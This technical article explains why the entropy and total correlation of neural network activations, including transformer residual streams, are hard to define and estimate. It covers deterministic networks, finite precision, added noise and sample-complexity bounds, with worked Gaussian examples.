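# Estimating the entropy and total correlation of neural network activations

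## What entropy and total correlation measure in a network's activations

Entropy and total correlation are quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how widely a random quantity spreads over its possible values. Total correlation measures how strongly the parts of a random quantity depend on one another, and it equals zero exactly when the parts are independent. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks compute their outputs, would like to know both for a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Both are difficult to calculate because their definitions use a probability density over hundreds or thousands of continuous dimensions, and nobody can write that density down for a real network.

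### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network processes its input in layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the network holds at one layer while processing one input position. In a language model a position is one token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) gives the update as two additions:

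x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A width of 2,048 dimensions is typical for a model with one or two billion parameters.

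In practice, researchers work from a large table of recorded vectors. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, ran three language models over documents from a public text collection, cut each document at 1,024 tokens, and recorded the residual stream at one million randomly chosen positions per model. This gives each layer a table with a million rows and one column per dimension. The same text always produces the same vector, so all the randomness comes from the choice of text. The entropy therefore depends on both the layer and the corpus, and the same layer will generally have a different entropy on computer code than on newspaper articles.

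### Entropy, discrete and continuous

For a variable with a finite set of values, Shannon entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of the value x. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has entropy ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, or one bit. Shannon entropy is never negative, and it sets the shortest average length at which anyone can encode the outcomes.

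Activations take continuous values, so any single exact value has probability zero. A density, the probability per unit volume around each point, takes the place of the probabilities, and an integral takes the place of the sum. The result is differential entropy:

h(X) = −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx.

Differential entropy has a similar formula to Shannon entropy, but its values mean something different. A density can exceed 1, so differential entropy h can be negative. A Gaussian (bell-curve) variable with standard deviation 1 has h = ½ ln(2πe) ≈ 1.42 nats, while one with standard deviation 0.1 has h ≈ −0.88. Differential entropy also doesn't count the bits that a continuous value holds. If we divide the line into bins of width Δ, the Shannon entropy of the bin label is roughly h − ln Δ. For the standard Gaussian, that is about 6.0 nats with bins of 0.01 and 8.3 nats with bins of 0.001, and it grows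 without limit as the bins narrow. It is safer to think of h in terms of volume, since e raised to the power h is roughly the size of the region that holds most of the probability.

### Mutual information and total correlation

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, give two equivalent forms for variables with a density:

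I(X;Y) = average of ln [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] = h(X) + h(Y) − h(X,Y).

Here p(x,y) is the joint density of the pair, and p(x) and p(y) are the marginals, the densities of each variable on its own. The average of the log ratio is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It compares the true joint distribution with the one the pair would have if the variables were independent. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Differential entropy* specifies that the version with three entropies holds only when all three are finite. Mutual information is zero only when the variables are independent, and applying a reversible transformation to X alone or to Y alone does not change it.

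Satosi Watanabe extended the idea to any number of variables in 1960, under the name total correlation:

TC(X₁; …; Xₙ) = h(X₁) + … + h(Xₙ) − h(X₁, …, Xₙ).

For two variables, total correlation is mutual information. The parts may be single coordinates of an activation or whole blocks of coordinates. *Measures of correlation and mixtures of product measures* (Austin, 2018) sets out the theory for variables of every kind. Total correlation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals, so it is never negative. Processing each part separately can lower it but never raise it. Austin notes that some other generalizations of mutual information lack this property and can be zero even when the variables are strongly correlated.

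Total correlation also measures dependence that doesn't appear between any two variables. For example, if a bit records whether two fair coin flips differ, any two of the three bits are independent, but together they determine the remaining one. The individual entropies sum to 3 ln 2 and the joint entropy is 2 ln 2, so the total correlation is ln 2.

Austin defines the total correlation of continuous variables by dividing each variable into finitely many bins, computing the total correlation of the bin labels, and taking the supremum over all such divisions. Using bins of small width Δ adds −ln Δ to each variable's entropy and −n ln Δ to the joint entropy of n variables. These terms cancel when the joint entropy is subtracted from the sum of the individual entropies. Unlike entropy, total correlation therefore keeps an absolute meaning for continuous variables.

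### Two correlated Gaussians

A small case shows how the quantities behave. Let X and Y be jointly Gaussian, each with variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.8. Each has differential entropy ½ ln(2πe) ≈ 1.419 nats. The joint entropy of a two-dimensional Gaussian is ½ ln[(2πe)² det Σ], where Σ is the covariance matrix, and here det Σ = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. That gives 2.327 nats, so

TC = −½ ln(1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.51 nats.

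Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates (X + Y)/√2, with variance 1.8, and (X − Y)/√2, with variance 0.2. These are uncorrelated and, because they are jointly Gaussian, also independent. The cloud of points has the same shape as before and its joint entropy is still 2.327 nats, but the total correlation is now zero.

| Coordinates | Entropy of first | Entropy of second | Joint entropy | Total correlation |
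|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.419 | 1.419 | 2.327 | 0.511 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 1.713 | 0.614 | 2.327 | 0 |
| Original, both doubled | 2.112 | 2.112 | 3.713 | 0.511 |

Doubling both coordinates raises each marginal entropy by ln 2 and the joint entropy by 2 ln 2, so the total correlation doesn't change. In general, multiplying a vector by an invertible matrix A adds ln |det A| to its differential entropy. A rotation has determinant 1, so it adds nothing. Doubling every coordinate of a 2,048-dimensional activation adds 2,048 ln 2 ≈ 1,420 nats.

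Both facts matter for transformers. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one can rotate it and adjust every matrix that interacts with it without changing the model's behaviour. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different total correlations among their coordinates, so a residual stream's total correlation means little unless the coordinates are specified. Scale is also arbitrary in the many transformers that normalize the size of the residual stream before every read. Doubling the embeddings and everything the layers add would leave the output of such a model essentially unchanged but raise the differential entropy by those 1,420 nats.

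### What interpretability researchers want from these numbers

One use of entropy is to estimate how much information a layer carries. Raw differential entropies are unsafe to compare between layers, because larger activations alone raise the entropy. Some published layer-wise "entropies" avoid this problem by measuring something else. According to *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), several entropy metrics applied to language models all amount to the entropy of the eigenvalue distribution, which describes how the variance divides among directions. For the two Gaussians, the eigenvalues of Σ are 1.8 and 0.2, or 90% and 10% of the variance, and the entropy of those shares is 0.33 nats. Rotating or doubling the variables does not change this value. It describes the spread of variance well, but it is not the joint entropy, which is 2.327 nats, and it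 ignores any structure beyond the covariance.

Researchers have also wanted to know whether a layer compresses its input. If X is the input and T the activation, the question concerns I(X;T), and an influential hypothesis holds that networks discard information about the input late in training and generalize better as a result. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, examine it in networks whose hidden neurons output only 0 or 1. The input fixes the activation completely, so knowing X leaves no uncertainty about T, and I(X;T) = H(T). In that setting, compression simply means falling entropy. (With continuous activations the true value is usually infinite.)

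Researchers also disagree about whether information about Y, the label the network should predict, rises or falls with depth. Processing cannot create information, so in a plain feed-forward network, where each layer depends only on the one before, the true mutual information I(Y;T) between the label and a layer's activations T cannot rise from one layer to the next. A measured rise there must come from the estimator, the rule that computes an estimate from samples. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to estimator settings, such as bin widths and neighbourhood sizes, whose bias can be larger than the signal in deep networks.

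Total correlation depends on the choice of coordinates, which complicates comparisons between networks but helps in finding a network's independent units. If some rotation brings the total correlation close to zero, the rotated axes are candidates for quantities the network handles separately. Liu and Han look for single directions. They first rescale the data to remove all linear correlation, then rotate it to make each coordinate as far from Gaussian as possible. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for whole subspaces. They learn a rotation, split the rotated coordinates into blocks, and shrink the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour within each block. Short distances between neighbours correspond to low entropy. Since rotation doesn't change the joint entropy, any fall in the summed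 entropies of the blocks is an equal fall in total correlation. Huang and Hahn rightly call this interpretation heuristic, since an entropy estimate would average the logarithms of the distances, while their method minimizes the distances themselves. The approach is attractive because the joint entropy is constant, so they can search for better coordinates without estimating it. They would still need its value to measure how much dependence remains.

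### Why the formulas need the density

Every quantity above is an average of log densities. To estimate h(X) from N recorded activations, one would average −ln p(x) over them. For total correlation, one would average the log joint density minus the sum of the log marginal densities.

This is easy for the two Gaussians because the formula for p is known. At the point (1, 1), the joint density is 2.6 times the product of the marginals, which contributes ln 2.6 ≈ 0.96 nats. At (1, −1), where the coordinates have opposite signs, the joint density is about one thirty-third of the product, which contributes −3.49 nats. Points like (1, −1) are rare, and the mean over many samples approaches 0.51 nats.

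Averaging −ln p(x) over samples would not be hard, even in high dimension, if we knew the density p. For a 2,048-dimensional Gaussian activation, −ln p(x) would have a standard deviation of √(2,048/2) = 32 nats, so a million samples would give its mean with a standard error of about 0.03 nats. We can inspect every weight in a real network, but the density of its activations also depends on the distribution of text, for which no formula exists.

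The marginals of single coordinates are much easier to estimate. A million samples are enough to estimate a one-dimensional density well, and one can also estimate its entropy from the gaps between neighbouring sorted values. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026), a paper on training image representations, uses this method for vectors in which the network has set all negative coordinates to zero. It treats the joint entropy as intractable in general, because estimators are lacking and the calculation requires too much computation, so it uses the sum of the marginal entropies as an upper bound. The total correlation is exactly the difference between this bound and the joint entropy. For the two Gaussians, the bound is 2.838 nats and the true joint entropy is 2.327 nats, but one cannot tell how loose the bound is without the joint density.

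Total correlation is also hard to estimate outside interpretability. Diffusion language models fill in several missing tokens at once as if they were independent, and the resulting error depends on the total correlation. One proposed schedule for choosing how many tokens to fill in at each step requires knowing this value. Zhao and Cai (2026), in *Adaptation to Intrinsic Dependence in Diffusion Language Models*, object that such values are typically unavailable for real high-dimensional data, and that estimating them accurately may take at least as much data as training the model.

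### Why a finer grid does not help

Counting samples in bins is a practical way to estimate the density in two dimensions, but not in thousands. Dividing each axis into ten bins gives the plane of the two Gaussians 100 cells, so a million samples average 10,000 per cell, enough for a good estimate. Each added dimension multiplies the number of cells by the number of bins per axis. At 2,048 dimensions, even two bins per axis, which record only whether each coordinate is high or low, produce 2^2,048 cells, a number with 617 digits. A million samples would leave almost all of them empty.

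When almost every one of N samples is the only one in its cell, the count-based entropy is about ln N, whatever the true distribution. Nothnagel and Geiger show this with independent random bits, for which the true entropy is known. With 1,000 samples, the estimate starts to fall below the true entropy at seven or eight bits and levels off near log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, while the true entropy keeps growing in proportion to the number of bits. They estimate that 10,000 samples, the size of a common image test set, are enough for a layer of about ten binary neurons.

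Estimates of total correlation are affected more, because only the joint entropy term saturates. With a million samples of 2,048 independent fair bits, the estimated marginal entropies correctly add up to about 1,420 nats, but the estimated joint entropy stops at ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats. The estimated total correlation is therefore about 1,406 nats, although the true value is zero. Wider bins do not help, because two bins per axis is already the coarsest way to divide every coordinate.

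Even when the density is known, the number of evaluations needed for numerical integration on a grid grows exponentially with dimension. With ten grid points per axis, it takes 100 evaluations in two dimensions and 10^2,048 in the 2,048-dimensional residual stream. Methods that smooth over nearby points or measure distances to neighbours need no grid, but Foresti and colleagues report, from earlier tests, that these methods also break easily in high dimensions.

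Any usable estimate therefore requires an assumption about the density. Evidence on how well such assumptions work comes from theorems, tests with known answers and measurements on trained networks. Theorems establish when the true value is finite and what accuracy any estimator can guarantee from a given number of samples. In the tests, researchers draw data from distributions whose true value they can calculate, such as correlated Gaussians, and measure the estimator's error. The true value is unknown for trained networks, so a measurement on one is only as reliable as its assumption about the density.

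## Theory: when the true value is infinite or depends on added noise

For many networks, the true mutual information or total correlation is either infinite or a constant that can be calculated from the dataset alone. This is because a trained network usually has no randomness of its own, so the input determines every activation exactly.

### Deterministic networks

A single neuron computes T = tanh(wX + b) from a continuous input X, with w nonzero. If T is binned, X determines the bin label, so the label's entropy equals its mutual information with X. Because tanh is strictly increasing, each value of T comes from exactly one value of X, so T is also continuous and the label's entropy grows without limit as the bins narrow. I(X;T) is therefore infinite for any nonzero w, whether w is 0.001 or 1.

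The same holds for whole networks. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, restate a theorem that if the input distribution has a continuous part, then for almost all weights I(X;T) is infinite at every layer, including layers with fewer neurons than the input has dimensions. The theorem covers nonlinearities that are smooth with a strictly positive slope, such as tanh, and those that stretch or shrink distances only by bounded factors, such as leaky ReLU. The proof shows that the correlation dimension, a measure of how many continuous directions a distribution fills, stays above zero throughout the network.

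A step function allows only finitely many possible activations, so Nothnagel and Geiger's binary networks have finite mutual information. The ordinary ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which can destroy part of the input, and passes positive values unchanged. The mutual information is still infinite if any neuron passes on a continuous range of values.

Researchers can avoid the infinity by treating the dataset as the whole distribution, with each of its n inputs equally likely. I(X;T) then cannot exceed H(X) = ln n. But with a strictly increasing nonlinearity, almost all weights send n different inputs to n different activations, so I(X;T) equals ln n at every layer, before and after training. The information about the label is constant too, since I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) reports binned estimates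 for a small tanh network with 4,096 inputs, which approached ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3 nats as the bins narrowed. The rises and falls seen with wider bins could not have been changes in the true mutual information.

### Language models and their finite set of activations

A language model's input is a sequence of discrete tokens. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a limit of 1,024 tokens per text allow about 10^5,230 different texts, so the activations at any layer can take at most that many values. A finite set of points has no volume, so strictly speaking the activations have no density. A density is an idealization that smooths over the gaps between points, much as physicists treat a gas as a continuous fluid.

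The exact entropy is also the same at every layer if different texts always produce different activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a complete transformer language model almost surely gives different texts different activations at their last token, even though some of its components merge different vectors. Normalization, for example, discards most of the information about a vector's length.

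Their proof treats the activation as a function of the weights:

1. Fix two different texts. The squared distance between their last-token activations is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
2. At least one choice of weights separates the two texts. For instance, an attention head can copy the first token at which they differ to the last position. The distance is therefore not zero everywhere, and randomly drawn initial weights make it zero with probability zero.
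3. There are only finitely many pairs of texts, so the same conclusion holds for all pairs at once.
4. A step of gradient descent cannot squeeze a region of weights that has volume into a set that has none. Training therefore doesn't create collisions either.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and smooth nonlinearities, and someone could still deliberately create a collision by giving two tokens the same embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues tested about five billion pairs from 100,000 texts and found no collisions in any model they examined. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest activations were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. They also exactly recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the activations of GPT-2 Small by trying candidate tokens one position at a time. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to each layer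 separately, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to the model's output probabilities.

This makes the exact entropy uninformative about the model. Suppose text carries 2 nats per token, so the first 500 tokens carry 1,000 nats. In exact arithmetic, the activation at the 500th token has a Shannon entropy of 1,000 nats at every layer from the first attention block onwards, whether or not the model has been trained. The theorem guarantees only that the information is present, and the later layers may be unable to use most of it.

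Exact total correlation is no more useful, because it depends only on the text and the width of the model. The proof also works for each coordinate separately. If some weights give two texts different values in one coordinate, renumbering the coordinates produces weights that do the same in any other. Each coordinate alone therefore identifies the text and has an entropy of 1,000 nats. With 2,048 coordinates, the total correlation is 2,048 × 1,000 − 1,000, or about two million nats.

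### What finite precision changes

Real networks round their activations. The common format bf16 uses 16 bits per number, so a single coordinate can take at most 65,536 values and has an entropy of at most 11.1 nats. In the example above, rounding alone reduces the total correlation from two million nats to at most about 21,700.

For whole vectors, *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) gives a bound that depends on resolution. If a model cannot distinguish vectors closer than ε, and all vectors have length at most r, a prompt of m vectors in d dimensions can lead to at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) different output sequences. The bound comes from counting how many points at least ε apart can fit in a ball. For one vector with d = 2,048 and r/ε = 100, the logarithm of the bound is about 10,900 nats. Halving ε adds about 1,400 nats, so a vector's capacity is defined only for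 a given ε.

von Strauss measured how coarse the rounding must be before texts collide. He ran Llama-3 and Qwen models in bf16 on film reviews and web text, then rounded each coordinate to a uniform grid. He found no collisions in bf16 or with 8-bit rounding. With 4-bit rounding, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in its deeper layers.

Rounding loses no information if the grid step is small enough to keep all activation vectors distinct. Let δ be the grid step, d the number of dimensions, and m the smallest distance between any two activation vectors. Rounding moves each coordinate by at most δ/2, so it moves a vector by at most δ√d/2. Two vectors therefore cannot round to the same point if δ√d < m. For the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, this condition is δ < m/64.

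Nothing guarantees that m is large. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that repeating the last token of a sequence changes the final activation by an arbitrarily small amount as the sequence grows, if the influence of positional information fades with distance. At some length, bf16 can no longer represent the difference. In a related test, they asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a zero. It began to answer "one" at around 300 digits.

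This is compatible with the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, which guarantees that the distance is above zero but doesn't set a minimum. Their five billion pairs came from ordinary text and code, while Barbero and colleagues chose repetitive sequences. So bf16 keeps ordinary texts distinct in the samples tested so far, but it doesn't do so for every possible text.

### Activations on a surface

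Even if the inputs were continuous, activations would often lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. A transformer's feed-forward block typically expands its input to several times the original width. If 2,048 numbers determine 8,192 hidden values, those values lie on a surface of at most 2,048 dimensions. This surface has no volume in 8,192 dimensions, so their differential entropy is minus infinity.

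The total correlation is usually infinite as well. The simplest case is two exact copies of one Gaussian variable, X₁ = X₂ = G. Every sample lies on the diagonal line, but independent variables with the same marginals have zero probability of landing there. The ratio of the joint distribution to the product of the marginals is therefore infinite at every sample.

The total correlation also depends on the coordinates here. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates √2·G and 0. A constant is independent of everything, so the total correlation is now zero. This value uses the Kullback–Leibler definition, because the entropy formula would subtract minus infinity from minus infinity, which is undefined.

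Counting dimensions gives a finite alternative. Alfréd Rényi defined the information dimension in 1959 as the rate at which the binned entropy grows with −ln Δ. It is 0 for a discrete variable and 1 for a Gaussian. It is also 1 for the pair of exact copies, although the pair has two coordinates. *Local Intrinsic Dimensional Entropy* (Ghosh and Motani, 2023) proposes a related measure, the number of dimensions around each point, averaged over the distribution. This measure stays finite, and rescaling the activations does not change it. But it ignores how probability is spread across those dimensions, so every continuous distribution that fills an interval scores 1, whether it is flat or sharply peaked.

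### Coordinates that are often exactly zero

ReLU creates another difficulty, because it makes many coordinates exactly zero. Such a coordinate is partly discrete and partly continuous, and it has no ordinary density because a single point carries positive probability. *Rectified LpJEPA* handles this by defining the density relative to a mixed reference measure, which adds a unit of weight at zero to ordinary length. If a coordinate is positive with probability q, its entropy becomes

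H = q · h(positive part) − q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

The first term is the differential entropy of the coordinate's value when active, weighted by q, and the last two are the entropy of whether it is active. For a standard Gaussian after ReLU, q is ½ and the positive part has h ≈ 0.726 nats, so H ≈ 0.363 + 0.693 = 1.056 nats. The information dimension is also ½, so multiplying the coordinate by 2 adds ½ ln 2 to its entropy, compared with ln 2 for an ordinary continuous variable.

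Total correlation keeps its usual formula if the same reference measure applies to every marginal and to the joint distribution. This approach handles exact zeros, but not activations that lie on a lower-dimensional surface. For example, two exact copies of a ReLU neuron still have infinite total correlation, because their positive values lie on a line.

### What added noise does

Adding noise makes all these quantities finite. Take the two copies of G again, where G has variance 1, and add independent Gaussian noise of variance s to each. Each noisy copy has variance 1 + s, and their correlation is 1/(1 + s), so

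TC = −½ ln[1 − 1/(1 + s)²] ≈ −½ ln(2s) for small s.

| Noise variance s | Entropy of each copy | Joint entropy | Total correlation | Total correlation after rotating by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.424 | 0.884 | 1.96 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 1.419 | −1.421 | 4.26 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 1.419 | −3.723 | 6.56 | 0 |

The relationship between the copies is the same in every row, but the total correlation rises by ½ ln 100 ≈ 2.30 nats with each hundredfold cut in the noise variance. The differences between rows come only from the researcher's choice of noise level.

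Rounding has the same effect. If we round both exact copies to a grid of width 0.01, the two labels are identical and their total correlation is the entropy of one label, about 6.0 nats. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 (s = 0.0001) instead gives 4.26 nats. Two reasonable ways to set a resolution of 0.01 therefore give values nearly 1.8 nats apart, even for a single pair of coordinates.

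A noisy or rounded activation is thus a different variable from the original, with its own entropy and total correlation. By Austin's result, adding independent noise to each coordinate or rounding each one separately cannot raise total correlation. The noisy value is therefore a lower bound on the exact value, though this bound is uninformative when the exact value is infinite. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction has the same distribution after a rotation, so it allows a fair comparison between two rotated sets of axes. Rounding does not, because its grid changes when the axes rotate.

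### Choosing a noise level

The strongest justification for a noise level is that the network itself has that noise. Goldfeld and colleagues require the randomness to be part of the network's operation, so they trained small networks with Gaussian noise in every hidden layer. They say the noise level should ideally be the one that gives the best performance on held-out data, but they sometimes raised it because estimation with less noise needs more samples. In *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) use dropout, which randomly disturbs neurons during training. They show that mutual information is finite when the dropout noise has a continuous distribution. Ordinary dropout, which only switches neurons on or off, would not be enough for continuous inputs, because each input could still produce only finitely many activations.

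Most language models run without dropout after training, so only the rounding of their number format limits the precision of their activations. This rounding is part of the computation, but it is too fine to be informative. If every text in a sample still has different activations after rounding to bf16, the entropy of the rounded activations equals the entropy of the texts.

The spacing between activations gives a more useful reference point. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that their algorithm still recovers the exact text if the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the activations that different next tokens would produce. Noise bounded below that level therefore doesn't change the mutual information with the text. Differences between layers or models can appear only with larger noise.

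Any such noise level must also scale with the activations. Von Strauss found that the distances between neighbouring activations grow with depth, mainly because the vectors get longer. Dividing by the average length at each layer made the distances roughly constant. If every layer received the same absolute noise, deeper layers would therefore appear to carry more information only because their activations are larger. Dividing by average length is a reasonable correction, but a few very large coordinates can dominate that average.

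A better choice would be the largest noise that leaves the network's predictions almost unchanged. This noise would hide only distinctions that the later layers hardly use, and doubling a layer's activations would double the noise level. This method still requires choosing how much the predictions may change and whether the noise should be equal in all directions.

Researchers can report results over a range of noise levels so that their conclusions depend less on a single choice. For the two copies, total correlation rises by one nat each time the standard deviation of the noise falls by a factor of e. This slope of one is the number of redundant dimensions (two coordinates minus one underlying variable), and it stays the same as long as the noise is small compared with the spread of G.

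## Theory: what samples can establish without assumptions

Once a researcher has fixed a noise level or a rounding grid, the entropy and total correlation of a network's activations are finite, but they must still be estimated from N recorded activations. Without assumptions about the distribution, these samples guarantee little about how close an estimate is to the true value.

### A rare component that the sample misses

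Proposition 2 of *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander, 2020) applies to any family of densities that is convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member, and has unbounded entropies. For any estimator, number of samples N, error C and small probability δ, some density in the family makes the entropy estimate wrong by more than C with probability at least 1 − δ. The family of all densities on a cube meets both conditions. Its entropies are unbounded because a density can concentrate in an arbitrarily small region.

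The proof constructs such a member:

1. Take an ordinary density from the family, with entropy h₀. Given N samples from it, the estimate falls within some distance b of h₀ with probability at least 1 − δ/2. Even a bad estimator has such a b, though it may be large.
2. Set ε = δ/(2N). Take a second density whose entropy is so far from h₀ that ε times the difference exceeds b + C + ln 2. One exists because the entropies are unbounded.
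3. Mix the two, drawing from the second density with probability ε and from the ordinary one otherwise. The mixture's entropy is the weighted average of the two entropies plus at most ln 2, so it differs from h₀ by more than b + C.
4. With probability at least 1 − Nε = 1 − δ/2, none of the N samples comes from the rare component. The sample then looks exactly like one from the ordinary density, and the estimate falls within b of h₀ with probability at least 1 − δ/2. That puts it more than C away from the truth. Both events happen together with probability at least (1 − δ/2)², which is more than 1 − δ.

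Entropy is the average of −ln p(x), and rare values can dominate an average without appearing in a sample. If a lottery pays an enormous prize once in a billion draws, a million draws provide almost no information about its mean payout. *Dimension-Free Empirical Entropy Estimation* (Cohen, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2021) points out that no finite sample can distinguish, with any degree of confidence, a nonnegative variable with mean 0 from one with mean M.

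This counterexample is too extreme to matter for real activations. With a million samples and δ = 0.02, the rare component has weight 10⁻⁸. To shift the entropy by 10 nats, its own entropy must differ from h₀ by about a billion nats, or nearly 500,000 nats for each of 2,048 dimensions. No number format can hold values on that scale. A 2,048-dimensional activation in bf16 has an entropy of at most 22,700 nats, so a component with weight 10⁻⁸ changes the entropy by at most about 0.0002 nats. Rounded activations face a more serious obstacle that doesn't require extreme values.

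### A guarantee from a known range and known smoothness

Pichler and colleagues also show that it is enough to know that every coordinate lies between 0 and 1 and that the density is Lipschitz with a given constant L. Changing the coordinates by a total of t then changes the density by at most Lt. The known range puts an upper limit on the entropy, and the Lipschitz constant puts a lower limit on it by ruling out tall, narrow peaks. If either is missing, the possible entropies are unbounded and Proposition 2 applies again.

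The estimator is a histogram. It divides each of the K axes into M bins, computes the Shannon entropy of the cell labels and subtracts K ln M. With probability above 1 − δ, its error is at most the sum of three terms:

- (LK/2M) ln(Mη), for the detail lost inside each cell;
- √((2/N) ln(2/δ)) · ln N, for random variation between samples;
- ln(1 + (M^K − 1)/N), for having too few samples per cell.

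Here η = (1/K)(2(K+1)!/L)^(1/(K+1)), and M must be at least 8.3/η. More bins shrink the first term but enlarge the third.

The table shows the best guarantee available from a million samples at 95% confidence for an example with independent coordinates, each with a density that rises linearly from 0 at the edges to 2 in the middle.

| Dimensions | Lipschitz constant L | Best number of bins per axis | Guaranteed error (nats) | True entropy (nats) |
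|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | about 4,000 | 0.05 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 8 | about 270 | 0.26 | −0.39 |
| 3 | 16 | about 72 | 1.5 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 32 | about 38 | 5.6 | −0.77 |

Pichler and colleagues call the theorem a proof of concept and warn that its bounds are loose, so actual errors would be smaller. But the third term reflects a real shortage of samples. With 10,000 samples, it is 0.10 nats for 2¹⁰ cells and 4.7 nats for 2²⁰ cells, which is consistent with Nothnagel and Geiger's advice that 10,000 samples are enough for about ten binary neurons.

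The third term is small only if M^K is small compared with N. At K = 2,048, with two bins per axis (about 3 × 10^616 cells) and a billion samples, the term is about 1,400 nats. Reducing it to 0.1 nats would take about 3 × 10^617 samples. But the theorem requires at least 23 bins per axis at this dimension, which raises the term to 6,400 nats.

The smoothness assumption also works badly in high dimension. For the 2,048-dimensional version of the density in the table, L is about 6 × 10^616, and the first term falls below one nat only with more than 10^620 bins per axis. If L is small, the assumption nearly determines the entropy without any samples. The smallest L possible for a density that falls to zero at the faces of the cube is 4,098. No point is more than ½ from a face, so with this L the density never exceeds 2,049, and the entropy must lie between −7.6 and 0 nats.

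Other estimators cannot avoid the dependence on dimension. Han, Jiao and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal rates of entropy estimation over Lipschitz balls*, study densities on a d-dimensional cube with smoothness s, which is roughly the number of derivatives the density has. For s up to 2, they prove that the worst-case error of the best possible estimator shrinks in proportion to

(N ln N)^(−s/(s+d)) + N^(−1/2).

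With s = 2 and d = 2,048, halving the first term takes about 10^308 times as many samples. If the density also stays above a known positive value everywhere, a faster rate applies, and halving the corresponding term takes about 10^77 times as many. Han and colleagues show that a standard estimate based on smoothing the samples falls short of the optimal rate by only the logarithmic factor, so a better estimator would gain little in the worst case.

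### A ceiling on the entropy that samples can certify

Perhaps a researcher would settle for a lower bound, such as "the entropy is at least 500 nats". McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that samples alone cannot support a large one. They consider any rule B that turns N samples into a number and is valid for every discrete distribution, meaning that the number is at most the true entropy with probability at least 1 − δ. Their theorem states that, for N of at least 50 and any k of at least 2,

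B ≤ ln(2kN²) with probability at least 1 − δ − 1.01/k,

whatever distribution the samples come from. The constant k is free to choose. A larger k raises the ceiling slightly and makes it more certain that B stays below it. For a billion samples, δ = 0.01 and k = 100, the ceiling is ln(2 × 10²⁰) ≈ 46.7 nats, with probability about 98%. For a million samples it is 32.9 nats. Certifying an entropy of 1,000 nats would take about 10^216 samples.

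The proof replaces the true distribution with one that has low entropy and produces similar samples. If the true distribution has at most 2kN² possible values, its entropy cannot exceed the ceiling of ln(2kN²), and neither can a valid lower bound B. Otherwise, the proof keeps the probabilities of the kN² most likely values and spreads the remaining probability evenly over another kN². The new distribution has only 2kN² values, so B must stay below the ceiling for it. Under either distribution, each of the less likely values has probability at most 1/(kN²), so by the calculation behind the birthday problem, N samples rarely contain any of them twice. When none repeats, the two distributions give the same probabilities for how many values appear once, twice and so on. B therefore behaves almost the same under both, and it must stay below the ceiling for the original distribution too.

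McAllester and Stratos assume that B uses only these counts, but an activation also has a position in space. A variant of their argument shows that positions do not help. Suppose we draw kN² points from the original distribution and define a new distribution by choosing among them with equal probability. Its entropy is at most ln(kN²). The probability that a sample from it includes the same point twice is at most 1/(2k). If no point is chosen twice, the sample's members are independent draws from the original distribution, positions included. Cohen and colleagues use a similar comparison between a uniform distribution on n³ values and one on n² of those values chosen at random.

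Such distributions exist in practice. A good pseudorandom generator can turn a 64-bit seed into 2,048 bits that pass ordinary tests of randomness. These bits have at most 44 nats of entropy, because the seed determines all of them, but they appear to have 1,420. Activations resemble this case to some extent, since the text determines them exactly.

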